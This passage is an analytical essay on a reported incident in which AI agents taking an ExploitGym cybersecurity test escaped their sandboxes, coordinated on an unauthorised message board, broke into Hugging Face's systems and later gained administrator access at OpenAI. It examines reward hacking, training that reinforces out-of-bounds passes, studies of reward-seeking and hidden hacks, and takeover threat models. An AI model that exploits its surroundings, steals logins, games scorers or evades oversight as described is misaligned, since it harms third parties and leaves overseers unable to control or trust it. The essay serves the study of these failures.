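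How large c must be to keep an agent within its bounds also depends on the agent's other options. If the task cannot be done as intended and the harmless method has no chance of working, the alternative to the break-in is certain failure, so the agent prefers the break-in unless c is greater than 0.0005. An agent with c at 0.0004 would therefore choose the harmless method when it could work and break in when it could not. On ordinary tasks, it would behave just like an agent with much greater concern for others.

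An agent that gives some weight to harm is less alarming than one that is completely indifferent to it, but it is harder to test. It could behave well on thousands of solvable tasks, and the developer still would not know whether it gives harm enough weight to behave well on an impossible one. The developer could train the agent to give more weight to side effects, but would have to know how tempting the worst case is before deciding how much more.

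### One skill for the target and its surroundings

To find an exploit, an attacker treats a program's constraints as possible flaws. The program's designers assumed that certain things could not happen, for example that a piece of data would never be larger than the space they reserved for it. The attacker looks for a case where such an assumption is false, then works out what that makes possible. The same method applies to a sandbox or a scorer, because their designers also made assumptions. Skill at finding exploits does not include knowledge of which systems an agent may attack. That knowledge has to come from the agent's instructions or from a general respect for other people's property.

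The distinction is especially fine in ExploitGym, because the agent must defeat the one security boundary that protects the flag while respecting all the others. Those other boundaries can be technically very similar to the one it must defeat.

In one case, agents used the skill that some of their test's tasks measure to take over the computer running the test. A fifth of ExploitGym's tasks concern the kernel, or core, of Linux, the operating system that runs many of the world's servers, including the machines under OpenAI's sandboxes. According to OpenAI's report, on July 19 agents noticed that their own machine had a publicly known kernel vulnerability, adapted an existing exploit for it, and took control of the machine.

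The skill also appears in work unrelated to security. The agent that tried to force an internet connection in May was completing a spreadsheet. Nobody had asked it to look for a vulnerability, but it treated the missing connection as an obstacle that might have a flaw.

This argument shows that an agent able to attack its target can probably attack its surroundings too, but not that it will. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and find weaknesses, have the same skill and are expected to keep to their contracts. Some models even refuse to use it on the assigned target. Wang and colleagues recorded that GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23, although the researchers had arranged for the providers' filters to be off. Having the skill removes a technical obstacle, but something else has to explain why the agents in July went past their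 bounds.

### The tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's data allow a rough test of the claim that agents look elsewhere when the intended route is closed. Over many attempts, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22% of them. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. By arithmetic, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

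(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

If the 93% counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 213 tasks, and at most about 15 of those were among the 700 that some model had solved. This concentration on unsolved tasks would be hard to explain if agents looked for other routes regardless of how their own task was going.

This pattern is weaker evidence about the agents' goal. An agent with a narrow goal would produce it, but so would one that had learned in training to probe its environment whenever a task stalled. An unsolved task may also be extremely difficult rather than impossible, though an agent whose budget is running out may find the two hard to tell apart.

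The benchmark's creators estimated by email that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible in the standard configuration, which switches off the usual security defences, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post whose author had studied ExploitGym before July. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, considerably more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, but a task that somebody has solved in the intended way cannot be impossible.

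The most likely explanation is that some of the answers OpenAI counted as correct were flags that agents had captured through the wrong vulnerability. OpenAI's version of the test apparently had no judge to reject such flags, which were common in the creators' own tests. About 70 to 160 such tasks would account for the difference. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's figure of 198 understates how many tasks had no legitimate solution, and agents were already passing some tasks outside the 198 by going out of bounds.

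"Brief notes" raises another possibility, that OpenAI ran the test with the usual defences switched on. This would make more tasks impossible. When Wang and colleagues reran the 157 tasks on which Mythos Preview had succeeded, this time with defences on, the model succeeded on only 45. But it would also widen the discrepancy, because OpenAI's models would then have found correct answers to 700 tasks under harder conditions than the creators had in mind.

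OpenAI gave the agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products offer. Its second finding was that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. The repetition formula applies here too, with the steps of a single run in place of separate runs. If each step has a 0.0001 chance of leading out of bounds, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 10% chance of doing so, and a run of 10,000 steps has about a 63% chance.

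Because OpenAI set the budgets, this is closer to an experiment than the comparison between solved and unsolved tasks. But a longer run gave an agent more time both to look for a way out on its own and to come across a message board that others had already built. The finding fits the idea that opportunities accumulate over a run, though it does not show whether extra reasoning also made the agents more willing to take them.

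Most agents never joined. There were tens of thousands of agents, so at least 20,000, and if OpenAI spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 had a task that no model had solved. Only about 1,200 agents used the message board. Even if all of them had unsolved tasks, more than 70% of the agents with such tasks never used it. Many may have had small budgets, and some may have given up or not found the board. An impossible task evidently made the behaviour much more likely but still not the usual response, as one would expect if q was small.

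### Knowing a boundary and giving it weight

The main objection to this view is that the agents recognised the boundary. The satnav in Trent's analogy plots a route through the park because its instructions don't mention parks, whereas OpenAI's agents knew which vulnerability they had to use, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

"Brief notes" draws on an extract of the prompt that Wang and colleagues used. According to the extract, the final exploit "must rely on the given vulnerability", and merely triggering it before succeeding in some other way does not count. "Brief notes" argues that, unless OpenAI changed the set-up substantially, it is hard to think of a story in which the model was obeying its instructions. In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn similarly counts breaking into another company among the clearly unacceptable ways of solving the task.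 Woodward's own description of the behaviour as cheating is also awkward for his conclusion, because an agent can cheat only if there is a rule to break.

Krentsel and colleagues distinguish a requirement that nobody wrote down from one that somebody wrote down but the evaluator failed to enforce. They count only exploiting a missing requirement as reward hacking, and they think designers can in principle close the gap in enforcement. The rule about which vulnerability to use was a written requirement, and OpenAI's scorer apparently did not check it. The instructions may never have mentioned the safety of Hugging Face's servers. "Incomplete goal" is therefore a reasonable description of how the task's wording left Hugging Face exposed, but a poor description of the cheating that led the agents to its servers.

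Defenders of the view can reply that an agent can recognise a boundary without giving it weight. In the calculation about the break-in, the agent knows exactly how much harm it will do, but this knowledge affects its choice only through c. On this view, an agent that writes "this is not allowed" and carries on is neither confused nor contradicting itself.

A small weight on harm fits the record better than a weight of zero. The agent that could have deleted Hugging Face's servers left them running, but went on using its stolen login. If the weight c is 0.0004, a break-in that does 100 units of harm is worth attempting when the task is otherwise impossible. One that does 1,000 units is worth attempting only if it raises the chance of a pass by more than 40 percentage points.

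But almost any choice an agent makes can be matched to some value of c after the event, so the reply explains little until somebody can say why the weight was so low. Anyone who gives this reply also gives up the claim that the agents simply did what OpenAI asked, since OpenAI had asked them to keep to one vulnerability. The incomplete goal is now the one the agents learned in training, not one that OpenAI wrote into a prompt.

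## The view that training rewarded going out of bounds

If the agents gave too little weight to harm, their training probably contributed. On this view, OpenAI's models sometimes passed training tasks by going out of bounds, were rewarded for it, and brought that tendency to the July test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argues that better infrastructure and safeguards will therefore not be enough. He thinks developers have to fix the training itself, which he says they do not know how to do.

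OpenAI has also moved toward this view. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue but now attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

### How one reward reaches every step

Suppose the manufacturer trains the locksmith by paying her for each correct number and telling her each time to do more of whatever she did that day. This is usually good advice. But one day she slips out of the workshop and copies the number from a ledger in the office. The clerk checks only the number, so the manufacturer pays her and gives the same advice, which now encourages her to slip out and read the ledger again.

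Reinforcement learning has the same weakness when the reward depends only on the result. The model attempts a task, the scorer marks the outcome, and the training algorithm makes every step of a successful attempt more likely. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that such a scorer can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark.

OpenAI has not published the method it used to train these models. The numbers below illustrate a common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used to train coding agents. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

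advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the steps of an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

A model might make 16 attempts at a task that is impossible within bounds, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. If one attempt passes by going out of bounds, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The advantage, which is the reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, is then about 3.9 for the pass and about −0.26 for each failure.

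| Passes among 16 attempts | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 3.9 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.7 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

A successful attempt is reinforced most strongly when successes are rare. This is useful on a hard task that has a proper solution, because the model learns a lot from the one attempt that found it. On an impossible task, only an attempt that went out of bounds can be reinforced this way. As going out of bounds becomes more common, each pass is reinforced less, but there are more passes. The eight passes in the fourth row have a combined advantage of 8, about twice that of the single pass in the second row.

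The algorithm credits every step of the successful attempt, including harmless ones such as reading the instructions. But all 16 attempts began by reading the instructions, and their advantages add up to zero, so the credit and blame for that step cancel out. A step that only the successful attempt took keeps its full advantage of 3.9. The model therefore learns mostly from what set the successful attempt apart from the rest of the group, which here was going out of bounds.

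This can reinforce probing even when it usually fails. Suppose four of the 16 attempts probed the sandbox for weaknesses and one of them got through. The combined advantage of the four is 3.9 − 3 × 0.26, or about 3.1. Each of the other 12 attempts, which stayed within bounds, has an advantage of −0.26, even if it stopped and honestly reported that the task was impossible. Such training would discourage giving up, which may be why OpenAI's agents so rarely did.

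Such passes can have an effect even if they are rare. If each attempt at an impossible task has a 0.1% chance of passing by going out of bounds, about one group in 63 will contain a pass. In the other 62, every attempt fails, so those groups do nothing to counteract what the model learns from the pass. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), which relays an article in Fortune, companies run tens of thousands of reinforcement learning exercises at once and rely on other AI models to set them up and monitor them. A person watching the scores rise may not see how the model is getting them.

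Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors noticed a similar problem in the scoring of the July test. According to Financiarul, they found that an agent unable to solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating. Trying to cheat therefore couldn't lower its mark, and Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the behaviour. But a test does not train the model, so its scoring can influence only an agent that already tries to score well.

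### What OpenAI found in its training records

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the actions, chains of thought and final outputs from millions of attempts in past training and test runs. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The vast majority of this cheating was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website or in earlier versions of a file.

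In a more serious case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and observe the outputs. It found a flaw in the set-up that gave it direct access to the hidden library, and submitted an exact copy. The submission earned reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

Another agent had to publish a post on a social media site running on its own machine, with the post's "updated" time showing a particular date and hour. The page had no control for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found a program with more privileges than it needed, used that program to take full control of the machine and changed the time. This too earned reward. Neither task called for an attack, and the second was trivial.

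OpenAI found that such probing was especially common when a tool or internet connection was missing or faulty. It tries to repair broken training tasks, but says it trains at too large a scale to easily ensure that every task has a proper solution. Some tasks were therefore impossible by accident, as in the worked example.

OpenAI also published a chart of out-of-bounds probing during one training run that contributed to the internal research model. The rate rose, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. According to the caption, the chart covers "some part of training", but OpenAI doesn't identify which part or quantify the rise in its discussion. It
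 published no matching chart for the other runs.

The chart also tracks how often the model probed, not how often probing earned reward. Probing might have increased because the model became more skilled or because later tasks were broken more often. The reviewers identified probing partly from the chains of thought, so the model may also have just become more explicit about what it was doing. Comparing this run with one in which out-of-bounds passes earned nothing would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI's report describes no such comparison.

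Records from one of the training runs show that unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent throughout, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to agents that should not have had it, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training with its official collaboration tool. Agents left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves, and others found the notes and inferred that other agents were present. If sharing then helped agents to pass, training would have strengthened it. This supports one of the explanations that Wijk and colleagues considered for the agents' helpfulness in July, that training had given them a habit of cooperating.

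The timing also supports this view. OpenAI says it trained the internal research model while agents had an unauthorised message board and a way onto the internet. After OpenAI rebuilt the service behind both, the agents soon found a new way onto the internet and started a new board by a different method. A memorised trick would have failed on the rebuilt service, so if training is responsible, the agents must have learned something more general, perhaps that a shared service is a good place to look for help.

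Outsiders have not been able to check most of this because OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI had little reason to invent a fault in its own training, so its examples are probably accurate, but it has not published enough evidence to show that reward caused the trend.

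OpenAI's training runs cannot fully explain this behaviour, because another company's model also cheats. Mowshowitz cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute showing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat on 7.8% of the institute's tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.6%. The two companies may have made similar mistakes in training, but these rates alone cannot show that they did.

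### Does the model want reward?

Training that rewards going out of bounds could produce two different kinds of agent. One seeks reward itself, so it works out what the scorer will accept and does that, whether or not the developer wanted it. The other has habits that reward happened to strengthen, such as looking for a way round any tool that fails, and need not think about the scorer. The first should stay within bounds once it is convinced that the scorer will penalise leaving them, but the second might keep probing even when nobody is scoring it.

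Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward gives an AI habits rather than a desire for reward. He imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which at that point are mostly about rubbish and bins. If the AI later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because its training never strengthened computations about pressing it.

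Turner disputes the common reply that, because training selects models for high reward, it should produce models that aim for reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it, which in OpenAI's broken tasks included probing.

Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for his rubbish-collecting AI. He says he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about tests, scorers and rewards, so it may think about the scorer during a successful attempt, and training will then strengthen those thoughts too. Turner accepts that this can happen in principle, and notes that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward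 on all of them, but strengthen the habits specific to each task only a little. Modern models train on a very broad range of tasks, and working out what the scorer checks is useful on almost all of them.

Behaviour alone is usually not enough to tell the two agents apart, or to tell either from a well-behaved one, because all three act the same way whenever the scorer rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing what a model believes about its scorer. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy learned that the scorer favours one style of code and users favour the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it thinks the scorer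 favours, the model is following the scorer.

Telling the model what the scorer prefers would not have worked as well, because it might have recognised the statement as a test. The conflict between the scorer's preferences and the users' also matters, because a model that learns only that the scorer likes a certain style may adopt that style on the assumption that users like it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints tended to follow the scorer more strongly. The model's preference changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The trend was clear on two of the study's four main evaluations and mixed on the others.

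They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the scorer rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

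In another comparison, training that rewarded two models for hacking their tests made both more sensitive to the scorer. The average shift towards the scorer's preferred style of code rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

These results count against the idea that training instils only blind habits. They are weaker evidence about the July agents, which ran on other models, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims about reward-seeking to the kinds of task they tested. Their method had also given a partly wrong answer in a trial on models with known loyalties. A model they had trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the scorer on three of four evaluations. They think the method was sound but the training had not made this model loyal enough to users.

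The July records allow a rough version of the same test. The agents could produce correct flags from the first night, and if they had simply learned to hand in correct answers, they would have submitted them then. Instead they waited, because they expected a judge to read their records. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had left this judge out, but Knox's finding, as Financiarul reports it, implies that the scorer could catch cheating. In either case, the agents held back because of what they believed about the scorer.

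Yet the agents helped one another, sometimes to their own disadvantage, which fits a habit of cooperation better than a wish for reward. The July agents therefore probably had both reinforced habits and a learned interest in the scorer.

The July test was not training the agents, so they could not have earned any reward from it, but they did want to pass. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, several similar motives are about as plausible. Wanting to pass a test may be one of them. It is also hard to tell whether a model wants such things for their own sake or as a means to something else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning about the real purpose of its environment had so many layers that it could support nearly any interpretation.

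### How far a rewarded shortcut can spread

Copying a hidden library is a much smaller cheat than attacking another company. Training can explain what happened in July only if what the agents learned from smaller cheats carried over to larger ones.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that training can teach a model to go out of bounds. According to Financiarul, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes in its tasks. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. This closely resembles what happened in July, except that Anthropic rewarded the shortcuts on purpose and the attack took place in an exercise.

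MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had shown in 2025 that reinforcement learning on coding tasks can turn a model's prior knowledge of how tests work into reward hacking. Hu and colleagues built on that set-up to test whether the hacking could also pass from one agent to another. They trained four small open-weight models on 1,461 difficult programming problems, using a scorer with three known weaknesses. A stricter scorer, not used in training, checked the results. They counted a submission as a hack only if it exploited one of the known weaknesses, passed the weak scorer and failed the strict one.

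All four models learned to hack. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the weaknesses, and some instructions also forbade exploiting them. The prohibition delayed the hacking and made it rarer but didn't prevent it. In another version, the models had learned about the scorer from documents earlier in training, and the instructions did not mention hacking. Two of the models then hid or disguised nearly all their hacks in their written reasoning, and the other two hid or disguised about 30%. OpenAI found that its July agents were very open about such plans in their chains of thought, but this result is a reason not to assume that other models will be.

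Hu and colleagues then gave code from two of the trained models to 14 others that had not been through this training, which could use it as a reference. The code was written for other problems and had passed the weak scorer. With ten examples from the trained model whose code had more influence, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The other trained model's hack looked less like ordinary code, and no model given its examples produced hacks in more than 28% of submissions.

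GPT-5.5 resisted copying another agent's cheat, but it often captured ExploitGym flags through a vulnerability it had not been assigned. A model that resists such copying can evidently still go out of bounds on its own.

The hacks could also persist after their original source was gone. Hu and colleagues arranged models in chains, where each model saw only passing code from the one before. Across the full set of problems, honest solutions gradually diluted the hacks. On hard problems, several chains kept hacking, and in one of them the hacks became more common as the justifications in the code grew more persuasive.

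A rough calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose an agent sees k earlier solutions, of which a small fraction x are hacks. The chance that it sees a hack is about kx. Let θ be the chance that it copies a hack it has seen, and let u be the share of its attempts that pass honestly. The fraction of hacks among the solutions it passes on is then about kθx / u, so hacking spreads if

kθ > u.

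With five examples and a 5% chance of copying, kθ is 0.25. If agents solve 80% of the problems honestly, the fraction of hacks falls by about two thirds at each step. If they solve only 10%, it is multiplied by two and a half. On an impossible task u is zero, so no honest solutions dilute the hacks.

Most of the tasks discussed on the July message board had never been solved, so it was close to that worst case. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, and if training had already given that model the tendency, those agents did not need to pick it up from one another. The board may have mattered more for the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and for spreading particular methods. Copying a trick in a piece of code is also a much smaller step than joining an attack on a company.

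### When people want the shortcut

OpenAI points out that people often want an intelligent agent to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw in training. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and it finds that a newer version of the software already contains the fix, the programmer will be happy. But if a developer sets the same task to measure how well the agent fixes bugs, using the newer version is cheating. The agent does the same thing in both cases, so a scorer that checks only whether the software works will give both the same score.

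This is a difficulty for most of the cheating that OpenAI found, since programmers normally look things up on public websites and in old versions of files. It is a much smaller difficulty in the serious cases. The agent with the hidden library had been told to work without access to it. The agent with the post produced the requested date and hour, but few people would want an agent to take over a computer to change the time on a post. A colleague would have said that the page had no setting for the time. A developer can refuse to reward an agent for seizing control of a machine without changing how training treats the doubtful shortcuts.

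The objection that developers cannot easily separate good shortcuts from bad ones does little to weaken the view that training was at fault. If the objection is right, some bad shortcuts will earn reward, as the view claims, so at most it makes the developers' mistake easier to forgive.

An agent may find welcome and unwelcome shortcuts through the same habit of looking for unexpected routes. If so, a developer who rewarded only welcome shortcuts could still strengthen the habit that leads to unwelcome ones. Hu and colleagues rewarded outright hacks, so their experiment does not settle this.

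The agents' first message board shows how gradual the change can be. They built it in May without exploiting any vulnerability, using login details that OpenAI had given them to install software. A sensible colleague might leave a note in a shared folder in the same way. By the end of that month, agents were using the board to share information that helped them get onto the internet without permission.

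## The view that this is an early form of loss of control

Training may explain the agents' habits, but it doesn't tell us what a more capable agent with the same habits could do. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, fears that people could lose control of an AI company this way, and eventually of much more. According to Platformer, she wrote that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

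The figure measures distance rather than probability. Cotra compared agents' behaviour in July with the typical reward hacks of six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit the tests that its code had to pass. She looked at how many agents took part, how closely they cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how much they deceived. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a secret foothold inside the company. She offered the figure as a personal impression, not as a METR finding.

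In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra said the older hacks took minutes. In a more ambitious case, a model that METR was testing accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then spent a few hours trying to hack into METR to restore it. The July projects ran for about five days, and some would have needed longer.

Cotra's forecast is also narrower than a prediction of takeover. She expects that within about six months the leading agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning agents running on the company's computers that nobody launched or is watching. For a takeover to follow, those agents would have to disable the systems meant to detect them, recruit newer models, and gain control of the company as it handed more of its work to AI. They would then have to use governments' and armies' dependence on that AI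 to seize power.

There are five steps, counting the rogue deployment itself. If each had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five happening would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Nobody has good estimates for these steps, so we can infer very little about the chance of all five happening from being "more than 50% of the way" there.

### Why almost any goal might do

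The theory behind this worry is older than language models. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that some instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it reach other goals, are useful for nearly every final goal. This claim is usually called instrumental convergence.

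Logins, computing power, internet access and freedom from interruption would help a software agent achieve many different goals, so someone who saw an agent acquiring them could not tell which goal it had. Dillingham applies this to the July incident in *Control Failure*, saying that nobody told the model to escape and that escape was not its goal, but that escaping was the most efficient way to get a good result on the test.

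On this view, an agent that gives little weight to boundaries will take such resources when they help and it can get them. A more capable agent can get more of them, so it can do great harm without any hostility, because people need the same resources or need the agent not to have them.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is not reassured when people say that OpenAI's agents were only doing what they were told. He compares them to the AI in a well-known thought experiment, which is told to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the whole world into paperclips. That AI is also only doing what it was told. Haggstrom makes the same comparison. He argues that if "didn't go rogue" can describe an AI that destroys the world for paperclips, the phrase no longer implies that there is nothing to worry about.

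Alexander, following the scenario *AI 2027*, also argues that training has given newer language models goals. Companies wanted agents that could finish long tasks, so they added training that rewards success. The paperclip story had become unfashionable because many people thought that language models, which learn to predict text, would imitate human characters and have no goals of their own. Alexander replies that this was true only of early models. An agent trained to succeed may have the goals of completing its current task, repeating whatever worked before, and gaining abilities that make it more successful in general. The last is the instrumental goal that worries Omohundro and Bostrom.

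### What the theorem on power-seeking proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They use "power" to mean, roughly, the ability to reach many different outcomes.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, A. The right door leads to a corridor from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. Give the four outcomes any four different values. There are 24 ways to assign those values to the outcomes, and in 18 of them the highest value lies behind the right door. An agent that always gets what it values most therefore goes right in three quarters of the cases, whatever the four values are. With n outcomes on the right and one on the left, the share is

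n / (n + 1).

If going through the left door means being switched off, most of these possible agents avoid it. They don't have to value survival to do so, because being switched off would stop them from getting what they do value.

The theorem extends this counting to larger environments in which the agent acts over many steps. It requires a kind of symmetry, in which the outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after the other. When this holds, the best policy keeps the larger set of outcomes open for most ways of rearranging the rewards.

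The theorem applies to a perfect optimiser in a finite environment that it can observe completely, which does not describe any language model. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), does not require perfect optimisation, but it still applies only to decision processes that a change of settings can easily redirect towards other outcomes.

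A larger gap is that the theorem gives every arrangement of the values equal weight, although developers do not pick an agent's goals at random. If training makes A the most valuable outcome for 95% of the agents it produces, then 95% of them go left and the theorem is still true. The theorem also leaves out other people. An agent can enter the corridor without penalty and nobody owns it, so the theorem cannot show whether an agent would break into someone else's building to reach it.

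The theorem therefore supports the claim that the same resources are useful for many goals. It does not establish whether training produces agents that would take those resources from others. That is a question about actual agents, and the events of July provide some evidence on it.

### What the agents gathered

| What the agents gained | What they used it for |
|---|---|
| Internet access through a Modal customer's sandbox | Research on the scorer, and later a base for the attack |
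| Logins to Hugging Face accounts | Requests for private datasets, then the attack |
| Administrator control of parts of Hugging Face | Searching for files and records |
| Programs on 11 Hugging Face machines that restarted themselves | Keeping their access |
| Administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, after July 13 | Replacing the programs they had to exploit with easier ones |

All these resources would help with many goals, and the agents used them for the test, though the connection was sometimes weak. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that it was a general capability that might help the group. She sees this as instrumental convergence, because the agents wanted more knowledge and freedom of action before they knew how they would use them.

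Longer runs and more cooperation make general resources such as internet access more attractive to agents, even if their final goals stay the same. Suppose an agent has 15 hours left and can double the speed of its later work by spending 10 of them on getting internet access. It would then have five fast hours, worth ten ordinary ones, so an agent working alone would lose the equivalent of five hours. But every other agent with 15 hours left that keeps working in the meantime and then uses the access too would gain the equivalent of five hours. If two of them use it, the group comes out ahead. With more than 20 hours left, getting access would be worthwhile even for an agent working alone.

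As far as anyone knows, the agents also mostly left alone valuable things that could not help them pass. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that they had gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code, yet the company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. An agent seeking influence in general might have used models that other people download.

The evidence for the second step, that agents with little regard for boundaries take what is within reach, is strong for this group of agents and uncertain for other agents. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, points out that systems built for ExploitGym are designed to get round internet restrictions and hack into servers. Cotra thinks the impossible tasks mattered more than the hacking theme. She cites OpenAI's account of an agent that also broke out of its sandbox and cheated on a biology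 task that depended on a missing or broken tool. But she and her colleagues could not rerun the test with different tasks, so they could not separate the two explanations.

The third step, from greater capability to greater reach, rests mainly on events after the period the investigators studied. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and obtained credentials for several internal systems. In a separate run the same day, a model from the same family as Astra, a newer and more capable OpenAI model, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

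These agents went further into OpenAI's own systems than those of the week before. They had found the earlier agents' messages, and Cotra suspects that they learned techniques from them, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from using a stronger model. This still supports Cotra's forecast, which depends on newer models building on what earlier ones leave behind.

### What nobody saw them do

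The self-restarting programs come closest to an attempt at survival. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, quotes Hugging Face's technical report as finding that deleting individual programs would not have stopped them, and says the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. But the programs preserved the agents' access to those machines, not the models themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) explains that the models kept running on OpenAI's hardware, where somebody could ultimately have shut them down. When something stopped most of the agents on July 12, the programs at Hugging Face did not restart them.

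The investigators also did not find agents starting new agents of their own. Extra agents would have been very useful, because every agent had a fixed budget and constantly tracked how much of it remained. Cotra believes that the agents lacked the necessary permissions during the period she studied, and that if one of them had found an easy way to do it, it would probably have posted the method on the board. If she is right, the lack of a rogue deployment was due to the permissions OpenAI had set and is not evidence that the agents were restrained.

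After gaining control of the OpenAI cluster, the later agents drew the security team's attention and quickly lost their access. Permissions cannot explain why they were so conspicuous. Agents that wanted to keep their access had good reason to avoid notice. Cotra herself calls their indifference to humans one of the most comforting aspects of the incident.

Cotra doubts that it would last. METR has people read transcripts for signs of cheating, and she thinks that if the ExploitGym paper had described such a check instead of an automated judge, the same agents would probably have made an equally ambitious effort to fool people. The agents can write poetry and give advice about a user's mother, so they know a good deal about humans. Her guess is plausible, but nobody has run the experiment.

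Alexander's questions from July point to a similar gap. He asked whether the AI would resist being turned off if being turned off meant losing a good score. The agents that stopped on July 12 had apparently not expected to stop, so they had no occasion to resist. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is otherwise among the most alarmed commentators, also rejects the suggestion that the models wanted to fool the grader so that their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would survive. He thinks the hope that the grader might get it wrong is enough to explain what they did.

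Almost all public information about the days after July 13 comes from OpenAI. Patel thinks it is plausible but unlikely that agents copied their weights elsewhere or left a hidden deployment behind. *…but have the weights left the server?* also considers an escaped copy unlikely, but calls on OpenAI to show that none got out. *On the Loose* states that the agents did not copy themselves off OpenAI's infrastructure. No published evidence contradicts this, but no outside investigator has examined that period.

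### Where Hammond draws the line

Under Samuel Hammond's distinction, as Astral Codex Ten relays it, the agents' actions in July count as misbehaviour rather than true rogue AI. The agents did not escape from their servers, which is his first condition for a true rogue AI. They only partly met the second, acting to evade human control, because they dodged security checks in their way but made no lasting attempt to keep people from stopping them.

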